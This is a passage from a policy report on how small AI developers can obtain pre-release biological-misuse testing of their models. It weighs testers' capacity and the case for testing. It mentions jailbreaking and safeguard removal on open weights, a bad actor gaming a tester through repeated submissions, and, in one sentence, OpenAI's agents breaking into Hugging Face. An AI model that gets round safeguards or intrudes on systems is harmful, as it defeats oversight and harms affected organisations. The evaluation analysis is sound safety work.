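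Hoefer's reply makes sense for a developer in Beijing that doesn't want to cooperate, but it doesn't help an American startup that would gladly submit an open-weight model for testing before release. That startup's remaining federal option is an agreement with the testing centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the centre plays a role in the framework, although the order doesn't mention it. The centre's biosecurity testers may see some covered models, but the order does not provide for a biological test.

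### AISI's criteria for choosing models

AISI has published more about its choices than the US centre. In early 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it said that it selected models by estimating the risk that they had harmful capabilities. Its estimates drew on the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. It said it would focus on the most advanced systems and consider both open and restricted ones.

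These criteria conflict for a small publisher of open weights. Anyone can download its model, which should raise the estimated risk, but the publisher has probably used far less computing power than the leading companies, which lowers the estimate. AISI has not said how it weighs these two factors. In practice, it spent its first year on systems likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models of the day, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. AISI acknowledged there that training compute is an imperfect guide and could miss other risky systems, and said it wanted a better method.

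The developer's nationality is not supposed to matter. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told Parliament in February 2025 that the institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and named chemical and biological weapons among the risks it works on (Kyle, 2025). The main obstacle for a small developer, British or foreign, is therefore how capable its model is.

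A test before release still requires the developer's cooperation. AISI is not a regulator, and the developer decides whether to release, according to Buckley (2024) in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, written for the trade association techUK. In August 2026 the government had still not announced mandatory pre-deployment testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes work with two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI does not appear to have published any case of a small developer requesting and receiving a test before release. It may have done such work in confidence, but a startup deciding whether to apply has no public example to follow.

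AISI does offer startups free software, an open-source library called Inspect for running tests and scoring models. It is meant for "start ups, academia and AI developers" as well as governments, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. A competent engineer can use it to run a question set or an agent task, but it doesn't include AISI's private biology questions or access to experts who could judge whether an answer would work in a laboratory.

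### The EU's threshold and the search for an evaluator

European Union law determines which developers must have their models evaluated. The AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the draft Great American AI Act. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. In either case, the developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), regardless of the developer's revenue and even if the developer publishes the weights.

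The Act does not require an outsider to do this work. The Safety and Security chapter of the general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, is stricter. The July 2025 version requires signatories to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others, and commits them to using qualified independent evaluators alongside their own staff.

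The code allows two exceptions to independent testing. One is for a model that is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process. The other is for a developer that looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to find one. A small company that no evaluator will take can therefore rely on internal tests without breaking the code. That is fair to the company, but its model is released without an independent check.

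Small and medium-sized signatories may contact the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, which may provide support or resources, but the code does not entitle them to a tester. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself under the Act, but it does so as a regulator, to check compliance or investigate a risk. A startup below the threshold is neither required nor entitled to have its model evaluated.

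### SecureBio and RAND

Nonprofits can take on smaller clients, and neither SecureBio nor RAND is known to have a written rule on whom it accepts. SecureBio's pre-release testing has mostly involved large developers. A startup can obtain SecureBio's question sets, as Reflection AI did, but they are much less useful to a firm without the engineers and computers to run them.

Once a model is public, a nonprofit can test it without the developer's agreement, as SecureBio could for its comparison of refusals. RAND's measurements of leading models also don't require developers to apply. For a private test before release, a small developer has to contact the organisation and negotiate. Neither SecureBio nor RAND is known to promise a set response time or a set price.

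### NIST's open testing programme

NIST runs one testing programme that takes applications from anyone. In July NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on private datasets. Participants must accept an agreement and a set of rules, and can send requests by email. NIST tests models first come, first served, and sets no minimum size for the company or the model.

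The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST will accept only "a very limited number" of others in the first phase. Later phases should take more, but their timing depends on capacity and interest.

The first tasks in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* include biology only as a subject for image analysis. They use vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A good score on the genomics task would show that a model can interpret a certain kind of scientific image, but not whether it would help people make weapons or refuse.

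AITE could in principle host a biological misuse test, because outside groups may submit datasets and tasks as well as models. For example, a nonprofit could submit a private set of virology questions. NIST says it will treat submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not secret.

NIST publishes the results, which is a problem for biosecurity tests. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, scores appear on the programme's website, and NIST plans a leaderboard that names each model. A ranking of downloadable models by their skill at a dangerous laboratory step would help an attacker choose one. Researchers already publish virology scores for open models, so one more general quiz might add little harm. For tests more closely related to building a weapon, NIST would have to give the results to the developer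 and keep them off the leaderboard, which the programme does not do now.

Small organisations can also apply to the NIST AI Consortium, where companies, nonprofits and public bodies work together on AI measurement. It has a task group on chemical and biological security. NIST invited letters of interest in May 2026 and expected to review new applicants about twice a year, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models. A startup could learn from the group and perhaps influence its methods, but membership doesn't include a test of its own model.

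### The conditions for getting in

The table shows the position in November 2026.

| Tester or programme | How a model gets in | Stage | Does it test for biological misuse? | Can a small developer apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreement; the centre also tests some published models unasked | Before and after release | Yes, within its remit | No written procedure |
| White House framework | Voluntary submission of closed, state-of-the-art models | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The order covers only cyber capabilities | It may ask whether its model qualifies |
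| AISI | AISI selects by estimated risk; tests before release need the developer's cooperation | Before and after release | Yes | No known procedure |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Legal duty, normally above 10²⁵ operations; developers find their own evaluators | Before and after release | Yes, for those who sign the code | It may ask the AI Office for support if it has signed |
| SecureBio and RAND | Private arrangement; published models need none | Before and after release | Yes | No known written rule |
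| NIST's AITE | Participation agreement and a queue | Any | No | Yes |

Most of these arrangements favour highly capable models, but they measure capability differently. The EU counts computing operations, the White House order uses a classified cyber benchmark, and AISI has looked for models likely to match the state of the art. None of these is a good measure of biological risk in a small developer's model. Counting operations is especially misleading when a firm fine-tunes someone else's model or trains a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), because the firm may do little training of its own and still end up with a very capable model.

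Where a developer is based matters most in the United States. The US testing centre signs agreements with companies that want to cooperate and studies Chinese models without their developers' help. A startup in France or South Korea does not clearly fit either group, although the centre could sign an agreement with one. AISI has the broadest stated policy, and the EU's duties apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

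A tester also needs the model at the right stage of development. A very early version may differ from the one released to the public, and testing a finished version leaves no time to fix problems. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the final one, though it had not yet decided how close the resemblance must be.

A full evaluation nearly requires the developer to share a version of its model without safeguards. AISI wants a helpful-only model, the ability to switch other safeguards on and off, and access to fine-tune the model further. It also asks for regular technical discussions with the developer's evaluation staff. At a startup, the engineers needed for these discussions may also be preparing the release.

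Finally, someone has to check that the applicant is honest. The institutes have published no rules on this, probably because they have worked mostly with companies they already knew. An open service could not rely on knowing its applicants. A person with bad intentions could register a company, train a model on pathogen data and submit it to find out whether the training had worked. If the tester returned a score for every task, the applicant could use the scores to adjust the model and try again.

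Checks on an applicant's identity, ownership and funding would catch some of these cases. A tester could also limit resubmissions and return only a broad result, such as "no concern" or "needs a full evaluation". But honest developers need detail to repair their safeguards, so testing would be less useful to them if everyone received only a broad result. It would make sense to give more detail to applicants who had passed stricter checks. Even with established companies, AISI has said that it was still working out how to disclose findings that bear on national security.

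### A startup with six weeks to release

Suppose an American startup with 40 employees has fine-tuned another company's open-weight model on biology papers and plans to publish the new weights in six weeks. It has modest revenue and no biosecurity staff, and it would like an outside test.

The White House framework excludes a small developer that plans to release an open model. EU law probably requires nothing of that developer either if it is modifying an existing model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Few small firms would use close to that much to modify a large model.

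AISI might be interested if the original model was close to the frontier. In its early lessons, AISI listed fine-tuning for a specific domain among the changes that could justify another test, and biology is a domain it cares about. But that list was part of a more sophisticated approach AISI hoped to develop, and the startup can't hold AISI to it. The startup could also write to CAISI, SecureBio and RAND, but it has no written rule from which to predict their answers.

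If one of the existing testers agreed on the first day, the timetable would be tight but possible. AISI's tests come in three tiers. A light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. If that raises concerns, a standard round with some manual work takes another one to two weeks. The most intensive tier, with full expert attacks and perhaps an uplift trial, can take several more weeks.

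| Step | Time | Weeks used, at the slow end |
|---|---|---|
| Agree terms and hand over the model (assumed) | 1 week | 1 |
| Light tests and report | 1–2 weeks | 3 |
| Standard tests, if needed | 1–2 weeks | 5 |
| Repairs and a repeat test | Whatever remains | 6 |

The first row is optimistic for a company that has never negotiated such an agreement. If the light tests found nothing, the startup could have its answer by the end of the third week. If they found something, the startup would have about a week after the standard tests to remove dangerous knowledge from the model and have someone check the result, which is unlikely to be enough. There would be no time for the most intensive tests. The startup would have to choose between delaying the release and publishing a model that a tester had just warned it about.

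The startup could fairly easily provide access to an unsafeguarded version by giving the tester its weights. Such access is often the hardest thing to arrange with a large company. Because the original model is already public, the tester could begin the before-and-after comparison with it immediately. If another tester had already studied the original and was willing to share the results, there would be even less work to do.

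Vetting should not take long either, because the company has an address, named staff, and investors whom a tester can call. The tester would still need to be careful with the report, because a detailed list of the biological tasks the model failed would show anyone who obtained it what to train next.

If nobody accepts the startup in time, it can still run tests itself. Inspect is free, and SecureBio might license some questions. An engineer could compare the two versions of the model in a few days, though without a biologist the team might not understand a worrying result. AITE would add nothing on misuse. The startup would probably publish on schedule without any outside biological test. CAISI or AISI could download the weights the next day and test them without asking, but by then other people would have copies too.

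## Whether smaller developers' models need testing

If a startup releases a model without outside testing, the risk depends on what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has. People who want public testers to test only frontier models assume that the largest companies' models carry most of the risk. If they are right, smaller developers' models should be clearly worse at biology, and an attacker should gain little by switching to one. Open-weight models are the best way to check this assumption, because anyone can test them and many small firms build on them.

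### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the ECI. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

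Other measurements give a somewhat longer lag. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's figure had the same flaw, the true lag would be nearly eight months. The post also says that people who test open models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version, which makes the models look worse than they are and so overstates the gap.

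Two further estimates of the lag cover only hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. AISI warns that its result supports no inference about other capabilities, so neither figure should be used as evidence about biology.

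Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the lag in months for biology, but some tests compare scores directly. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that papers tend to leave out) and its ability to troubleshoot experiments. The open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI did not yet consider this level of capability highly dangerous. In its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, gpt-oss did worse than the closed model o3, which itself fell below the company's "High" capability level for biological risk.

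RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2026. Steph Guerra told RAND in an interview that her team had evaluated a few open-weight models for biosecurity risk and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the models' safeguards was easy and cheap. "Quite comparable" is vague and could mean the models trail by one month or by six, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the largest companies' models matter.

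However, an open model could score almost the same overall as a closed one while being well behind on the few tasks that would matter most to an attacker. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer usefully measure what models can do, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. These findings are the best evidence for concentrating testing on frontier models. They are also a reason to give open models harder tests before concluding that they match closed ones.

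Guerra also cautions that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". That weakens the case for urgently testing any model, large or small. But once a closed model crosses such a threshold, a downloadable equivalent could follow four to eight months later.

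Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek lead the open-weight field and are sizeable companies. They count as smaller developers only because they have no standing testing agreement with a government. A ten-person firm could not train a model like GLM-5.2, but it can download one in an afternoon and release a modified version.

### What a compute threshold misses

Epoch AI's figures show how far a regulator could go wrong by using computing power to choose which models need testing. Some of the estimates are rough, and Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

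| Model | Weights | Estimated training operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1×10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6×10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Open | 4.9×10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2×10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8×10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model trained with about a quarter as much computing power. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but this helps only if someone notices them. The threshold of 10²⁶ in the draft Great American AI Act would exclude all five models.

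### Biological AI models

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra describes three ways AI could contribute to a biological attack. It could help a person acquire a weapon, help them get past controls on materials, or produce a design that does not exist in nature. Chatbots mainly raise the first concern, while models trained on DNA or protein sequences raise the third. Scientists have already used AI models to design new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people.

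Compute thresholds set for general-purpose models are even less useful for specialized biological models. The nonprofit Arc Institute led the development of Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters. Training it took about 2.25×10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. Even a lower threshold would not bring Evo 2 under the EU's systemic-risk rules, because they apply to general-purpose models and Evo 2 is specialized.

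The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) proposed a more targeted approach in a submission to NIST. It recommended scrutiny, such as a risk review or an evaluation before release, for three classes of biological model:

- models whose developers claim they have a capability of concern
- models trained on highly sensitive biological data
- models trained with more computing power than the limit in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

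For models trained mainly on biological sequences, that limit was 10²³ operations, and training Evo 2 took more than 20 times as many. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the limit no longer has legal force, but a tester could still use it. The proposal is appealing because most academic models would fall outside all three classes. The first class is its weakest part, because a developer can avoid scrutiny by claiming less about its model. The second class is harder to evade if testers can inspect the training data, and it covers small models that a compute limit would miss.

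The type of developer also matters, apart from its size. Drug companies usually keep their tools and data private. Guerra told Axios that she worries more about open tools from universities and research institutes. These groups are small, seldom have security staff, and publish their work as part of their job.

Until recently, a would-be attacker needed considerable training to use these tools. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on general-purpose models could carry out the first steps of using them, which could reduce the training an attacker needs. They recommend testing whether agents can also complete designs. As agents improve, a published biological model can become more dangerous without changing, so a test done at release can go out of date and testers would have to repeat it with newer agents.

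### The marginal-risk argument

Some developers argue that a new model matters only for what it adds to the models already available. Let $A$ be the set of models an attacker can get today, $m$ the new model, and $R$ the risk from a given set. The marginal risk of $m$ is

$$\Delta R(m) = R(A \cup \{m\}) - R(A)$$

If attackers choose the best tool for the job, any model no better than the best one in $A$ has zero marginal risk.

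Meta reasoned this way about its Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta gave it a set of chemistry and biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test and private tests of knowledge about pathogens. The model consistently scored at or below the level of three comparable open models: Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. Because Meta had to test the model to find this out, the result supports stopping after a short round of tests but not skipping tests altogether.

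The argument can work for fine-tuned models without any test. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on legal contracts and publishes the result. The original is already public, and contracts teach a model nothing about viruses. The extra training may have weakened the model's refusals, but an attacker could easily remove the original's refusals anyway. The company has added almost nothing to the danger, so testing its model would waste the tester's time. The same reasoning would apply to most fine-tuned versions of public models.

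Some smaller developers' models would still need testing. A firm that trains an open model on laboratory protocols, or on the answers of a stronger closed model, may add knowledge that the original lacked. A firm that fine-tunes a closed model through its owner's servers needs a different comparison, because the public has never had that model without its safeguards. If the extra training weakens those safeguards, the firm's customers may get answers that the original would have refused.

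A model can also add to the risk without raising the best available score, by being cheaper or by running on an ordinary computer. In UK AISI's hacking tests, a long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weaker model, but an attacker who wanted to make thousands of attempts might still prefer it.

A more serious objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose a tester excuses any model that scores less than 3 points above the best one available, and each new release is 2 points better than the last. Every release is excused, so after ten releases the best available model is 20 points better and nobody has tested any of them. Large companies make similar chains of comparisons. Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in biological risk, and then acknowledged that Opus 4.8 without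 safeguards would probably match or exceed 4.7. Each judgement may be reasonable, but after enough of them the latest model can differ greatly from the first. The remedy is to compare each new model with the last one that was fully evaluated, and to do another full evaluation once the difference is large enough.

The model used for comparison may also never have been suitably tested. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation approaches that they recommend for open weights, and most met none. A developer could fall short of these recommendations and still have run some biology tests. Even so, knowing that a new model is no more dangerous than existing ones is little reassurance if nobody knows how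 dangerous those are.

A defender of the argument can reply that the baseline model only has to be available, not safe, because an attacker who can already download a dangerous model gains nothing from a second one. The reply is logically sound, but it assumes that somebody has run the same tests on both models. Otherwise, the developer is guessing at the difference. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also points out that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are free. If so, the largest companies could use the same argument to excuse themselves from safeguarding their closed models.

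The argument is convincing for a model trained on legal contracts, but not for one that may be the best available at something. To tell the two apart, a tester needs to know what the model was built from, what data it was trained on and, if either is in doubt, how it scores on a short test.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The timing of a test matters much more for open-weight models than for closed ones. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company could see this because Claude runs on servers it controls, and it banned the accounts, reported them and strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot monitor or recall copies that people run on their own computers.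 If a tester finds a serious problem three weeks after release, the developer of a closed model can still end the public's exposure, whereas exposure to an open model is permanent.

CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models used for comparison, though it might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. But CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights, too late to change the release.

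A developer can make time for testing by releasing a model in stages. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the tests that the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, ran together between those dates. They tested only hacking, but eleven days would also be enough for a set of automated biology questions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, with a risk assessment to decide which one suits a model. A small firm could adopt either approach at little cost, provided it has servers to host the model in the meantime.

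Supporters of open-weight models worry that such tests could become a way to ban them. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit these models. The companies accepted that the risks are "real and distinct" but argued that defenders need capable models too. For example, Hugging Face had recently used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on closed models had blocked the work.

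The letter opposes prohibition, and testing a model before release does not prohibit anything. But a test does little good if nobody will act on a bad result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that British and American government bodies have both recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, yet have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. For now, a small developer that received a worrying report would have to decide for itself whether to withhold the weights.

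### The case for each kind of developer

The case for testing is strongest for open-weight models that approach or exceed the best ones already available for download, and these should have a biological test before release. There is good evidence that such models trail the frontier by months rather than years and that users can remove their safeguards. The evidence that they come close to closed models in biology is moderate, since it rests on a few comparisons and on benchmarks that may miss the hardest tasks. Evidence that these models would let someone carry out an attack remains weak. A model well behind the best open ones needs only a short test to confirm that it is.

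The case for testing is weaker when a startup sells access to its own closed model. An attacker who can download GLM-5.2 has little reason to use a less capable model on a server that keeps records. The startup can also fix its safeguards after release, so a late test is still useful. This conclusion relies mostly on reasoning, because the published comparisons focus on large companies and open-weight models. It would change if the startup's model were close to the frontier, which is a factor in AISI's selection criteria.

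Most firms that fine-tune another company's model need no biological test of their own, provided the original model is public and their data has nothing to do with biology. Firms do need a test if they train on biological data or if their fine-tuning might weaken a closed model's safeguards. These exceptions again rest mainly on reasoning. A tester could cheaply add evidence by running the same questions on a few dozen models before and after fine-tuning.

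For biological AI models, the Johns Hopkins criteria are a sensible starting point, and only a few models would need testing under them. The evidence is thinner than for chatbots and consists mainly of expert judgement, early tests of agents and the design of viruses that infect bacteria. But specialised models have fewer close substitutes, so a new one is more likely to give an attacker something they could not already get. Even a small university group that trains a large model on data about human viruses should have it evaluated before publishing the weights, while a group whose model designs enzymes for washing powder can publish without waiting for an evaluation.

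## How many models the testers could handle

Most fine-tuned models need no biological test, but the rest could still outnumber the models that testers now take on. The open-weight families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed appeared at a rate of about 28 a year, and startups' closed models would add to that. Nobody appears to have estimated how many smaller developers would apply for a free test. The number of models a team of a given size could test is easier to estimate, because testers have published some figures on their output, staffing and test times.

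### What the testers get through now

On 5 May 2026 CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were not yet public. If the count began with the centre's first agreements in August 2024, that is about two a month. The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, a little over one a month. The totals aren't comparable because AISI counted systems, each of which may have gone through several rounds of tests, while CAISI counted evaluations, one of which may have been a single hacking test of a model already on sale.

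Neither institute says how many of its tests concerned biology. The large biology-specific counts come from automated tests, such as SecureBio's comparison of refusals across 52 models. Fully evaluating even ten models would take much more work.

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Two years earlier it had just over 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Its staff also work on hacking, chemical weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour, so the biology team must be much smaller than 100. Transformer's comparison of the two institutes implies that the US centre had about 30 staff at most.

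The US centre has also had trouble keeping people. A report carried by ABC News in November 2026 called it "tiny" and mentioned departures without giving a number. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Since March 2026 the centre's staff have also helped the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to evaluate AI tools before agencies use them (FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*). However, the centre can draw on the TRAINS Taskforce, which it convenes and whose specialists from across government give feedback on evaluations. For biology, their expertise could matter more than the centre's own headcount, although they have their own jobs to do.

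SecureBio does not appear to publish the size of its AI team. Seven of the 19 researchers listed on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) worked there, which suggests a team of at least about seven in early 2026. Even a team three times that size could not run full evaluations for dozens of small firms while continuing to write new tests.

### What runs out first

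No tester has explained publicly what limits the number of models it can test, so any ranking of the shortages is partly guesswork. The most likely shortages are of biologists with security clearance, test questions that no model has seen, secure computing, and time to test before a model's release.

Computing power is probably the easiest limit to fix, since money can buy more of it. Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that in February 2026 NIST asked companies whether they could host open-weight models for the US centre. NIST wanted suppliers that could set up a newly released model quickly, handle sudden increases in use, and keep none of the data. A service for smaller developers would need the same kind of hosting, because many of them would hand over their weights.

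A tester working with a large company usually has a hard deadline because the company has already announced a release date, but good preparation can save a lot of time. In the spring of 2026, AISI's attack team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times. The institute also published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. A small developer can also postpone a release, though this may be difficult.

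Specialists are harder to find. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. That limit must make it hard to hire AI engineers. It probably matters less for biologists, who rarely get such offers, but the tester needs biologists who know how work with dangerous viruses goes wrong, can follow an AI agent's transcript, and can get a security clearance. Few people meet all three conditions. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government promised AISI an extra £120 million in October 2026. AISI can use the money to hire more of these specialists, but training new ones will take time.

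Unseen questions are the other serious shortage, and an open service would use them up faster than the present system. If a startup hosts its own model, the tester must send the questions to the startup's servers, where someone could record them. A leak from any one of a hundred small firms would spoil the test for everyone. The risk is much lower with open weights, which the tester can run on its own machines. A technical fix may also be possible. In March 2026 the US centre began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

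The scarcest resource is probably unseen questions for screening tests and biologists for full evaluations. Biologists also write the questions, so the same small group of people limits both kinds of testing.

### A service in stages

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises guidance published by France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) for evaluators with limited time, computing, access and expertise. Evaluators should first establish what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests, go deeper only if the results give them a reason to, and make the limitations clear in their report.

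A service for smaller developers could apply this in four stages:

1. **Intake.** The developer states what the model was built from, what data went into it and how it will be released. The tester checks who the applicant is and asks what the developer would do with a bad result. If no plausible result would change anything, as with a public model fine-tuned on legal contracts, whose marginal risk is close to zero, the process stops here.
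2. **Screening test.** The tester runs private question sets on a version without refusals, and compares the scores with those of the last model that went through a full evaluation. This takes about a week.
3. **Full evaluation.** Biologists and engineers set agent tasks, read the transcripts and attack the finished safeguards. This happens only if the screening test raises a concern.
4. **Retest.** After the developer has made repairs, the tester repeats the parts that went badly, using new questions in case the developer has trained on the old ones.

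INESIA's first step saves the most work. A publisher of open weights has to decide whether to release the model, while a startup with a closed model mainly has to decide which filters to install. A tester who didn't identify these decisions first might give both firms the same tests.

The second stage has guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include INESIA, AISI, the US centre and the European Union. The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls automated tests particularly valuable as a "baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review". It tells evaluators to check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample. It also tells them to adapt their prompts, because a prompt that works badly on a particular model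 reveals little about what that model can do. Both jobs need skilled people, so a week of screening takes staff time as well as machine time. The document doesn't cover refusal tests, agent tasks, expert assessment or uplift studies, so most of the third stage still lacks agreed guidance from the network.

Evaluators can save money by asking fewer questions, but the result becomes less precise. For a test of $n$ questions on which a model scores a proportion $p$, the 95% margin of error is roughly

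$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 50% on 107 questions, the number of text-only virology questions Reflection AI used, has a margin of error of 9 to 10 percentage points either way. With 50 questions, the margin would be about 14 points. Asking each question several times, as AISI usually does, reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers but doesn't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of questions. A screening test can therefore distinguish a weak model from a strong one but cannot reliably rank two that score within a few points of each other. The network considers it an open question whether versions of tests that use less computing count as good practice.

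### An invented year with 150 models

The figures in this example are invented. A service employs twelve evaluators who each work 44 weeks a year, for a total of 528 person-weeks. A screening test takes one person-week and a full evaluation takes 24 (four people for six weeks). During the year, 150 models pass intake.

| Plan | Person-weeks needed | Compared with 528 available |
|---|---|---|
| Fully evaluate all 150 | 3,600 | Nearly seven times too many |
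| Screen all 150, fully evaluate 30 | 870 | About 65% too many |
| Screen all 150, fully evaluate 15 | 510 | Fits, with 18 left over |

How many models go on to a full evaluation depends on the accuracy of the screening test. Suppose that 8 of the 150 truly warrant one. The screening test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 6% of the other 142. The number it sends on is

$$0.90 \times 8 + 0.06 \times 142 \approx 7.2 + 8.5 \approx 16$$

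It misses about one of the eight. Screening 150 models and fully evaluating 16 would take 534 person-weeks, slightly more than the service has, with no time left for retests. The manager would have to hire another evaluator or turn some developers away.

More than half of the full evaluations in this example go to models that didn't need one. Each extra percentage point of false alarms adds about 34 person-weeks of work, while catching all eight dangerous models instead of 90% of them would add only about 19 person-weeks. False alarms add so much work because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. A manager under pressure will want to raise the score at which a model gets flagged, but raising it is also the easiest way to miss a dangerous model.

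Even so, screening helps a lot. If the service skipped it and chose models at random, it could fully evaluate 22 in the year and would expect to find about one of the eight, compared with about seven when it screens first.

The annual totals also don't show how long models wait. Screening occupies three or four evaluators all year, which leaves enough people for two full evaluations at a time. If the screening test flags four models in the same week, two of them have to wait six weeks for a full evaluation to start. If a startup planned to release one of those two in six weeks, it would reach its release date just as the evaluation began.

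The case for screening would be weaker if fewer developers applied. At 28 models a year, the rate at which those open-weight families appeared, fully evaluating every model would take 672 person-weeks, a year's work for fifteen or sixteen evaluators. But even twelve evaluators is a lot for this work, given that AISI has about 100 staff for all its subjects.

### What a cheap screen can show

Nobody appears to have measured the two most important numbers in the example, the 90% and the 6%, for a biological screening test. Two studies from February 2026 give some idea of what a high or low score on a question set means. Both tested novices with leading models from mid-2025, one in a laboratory and the other on computers.

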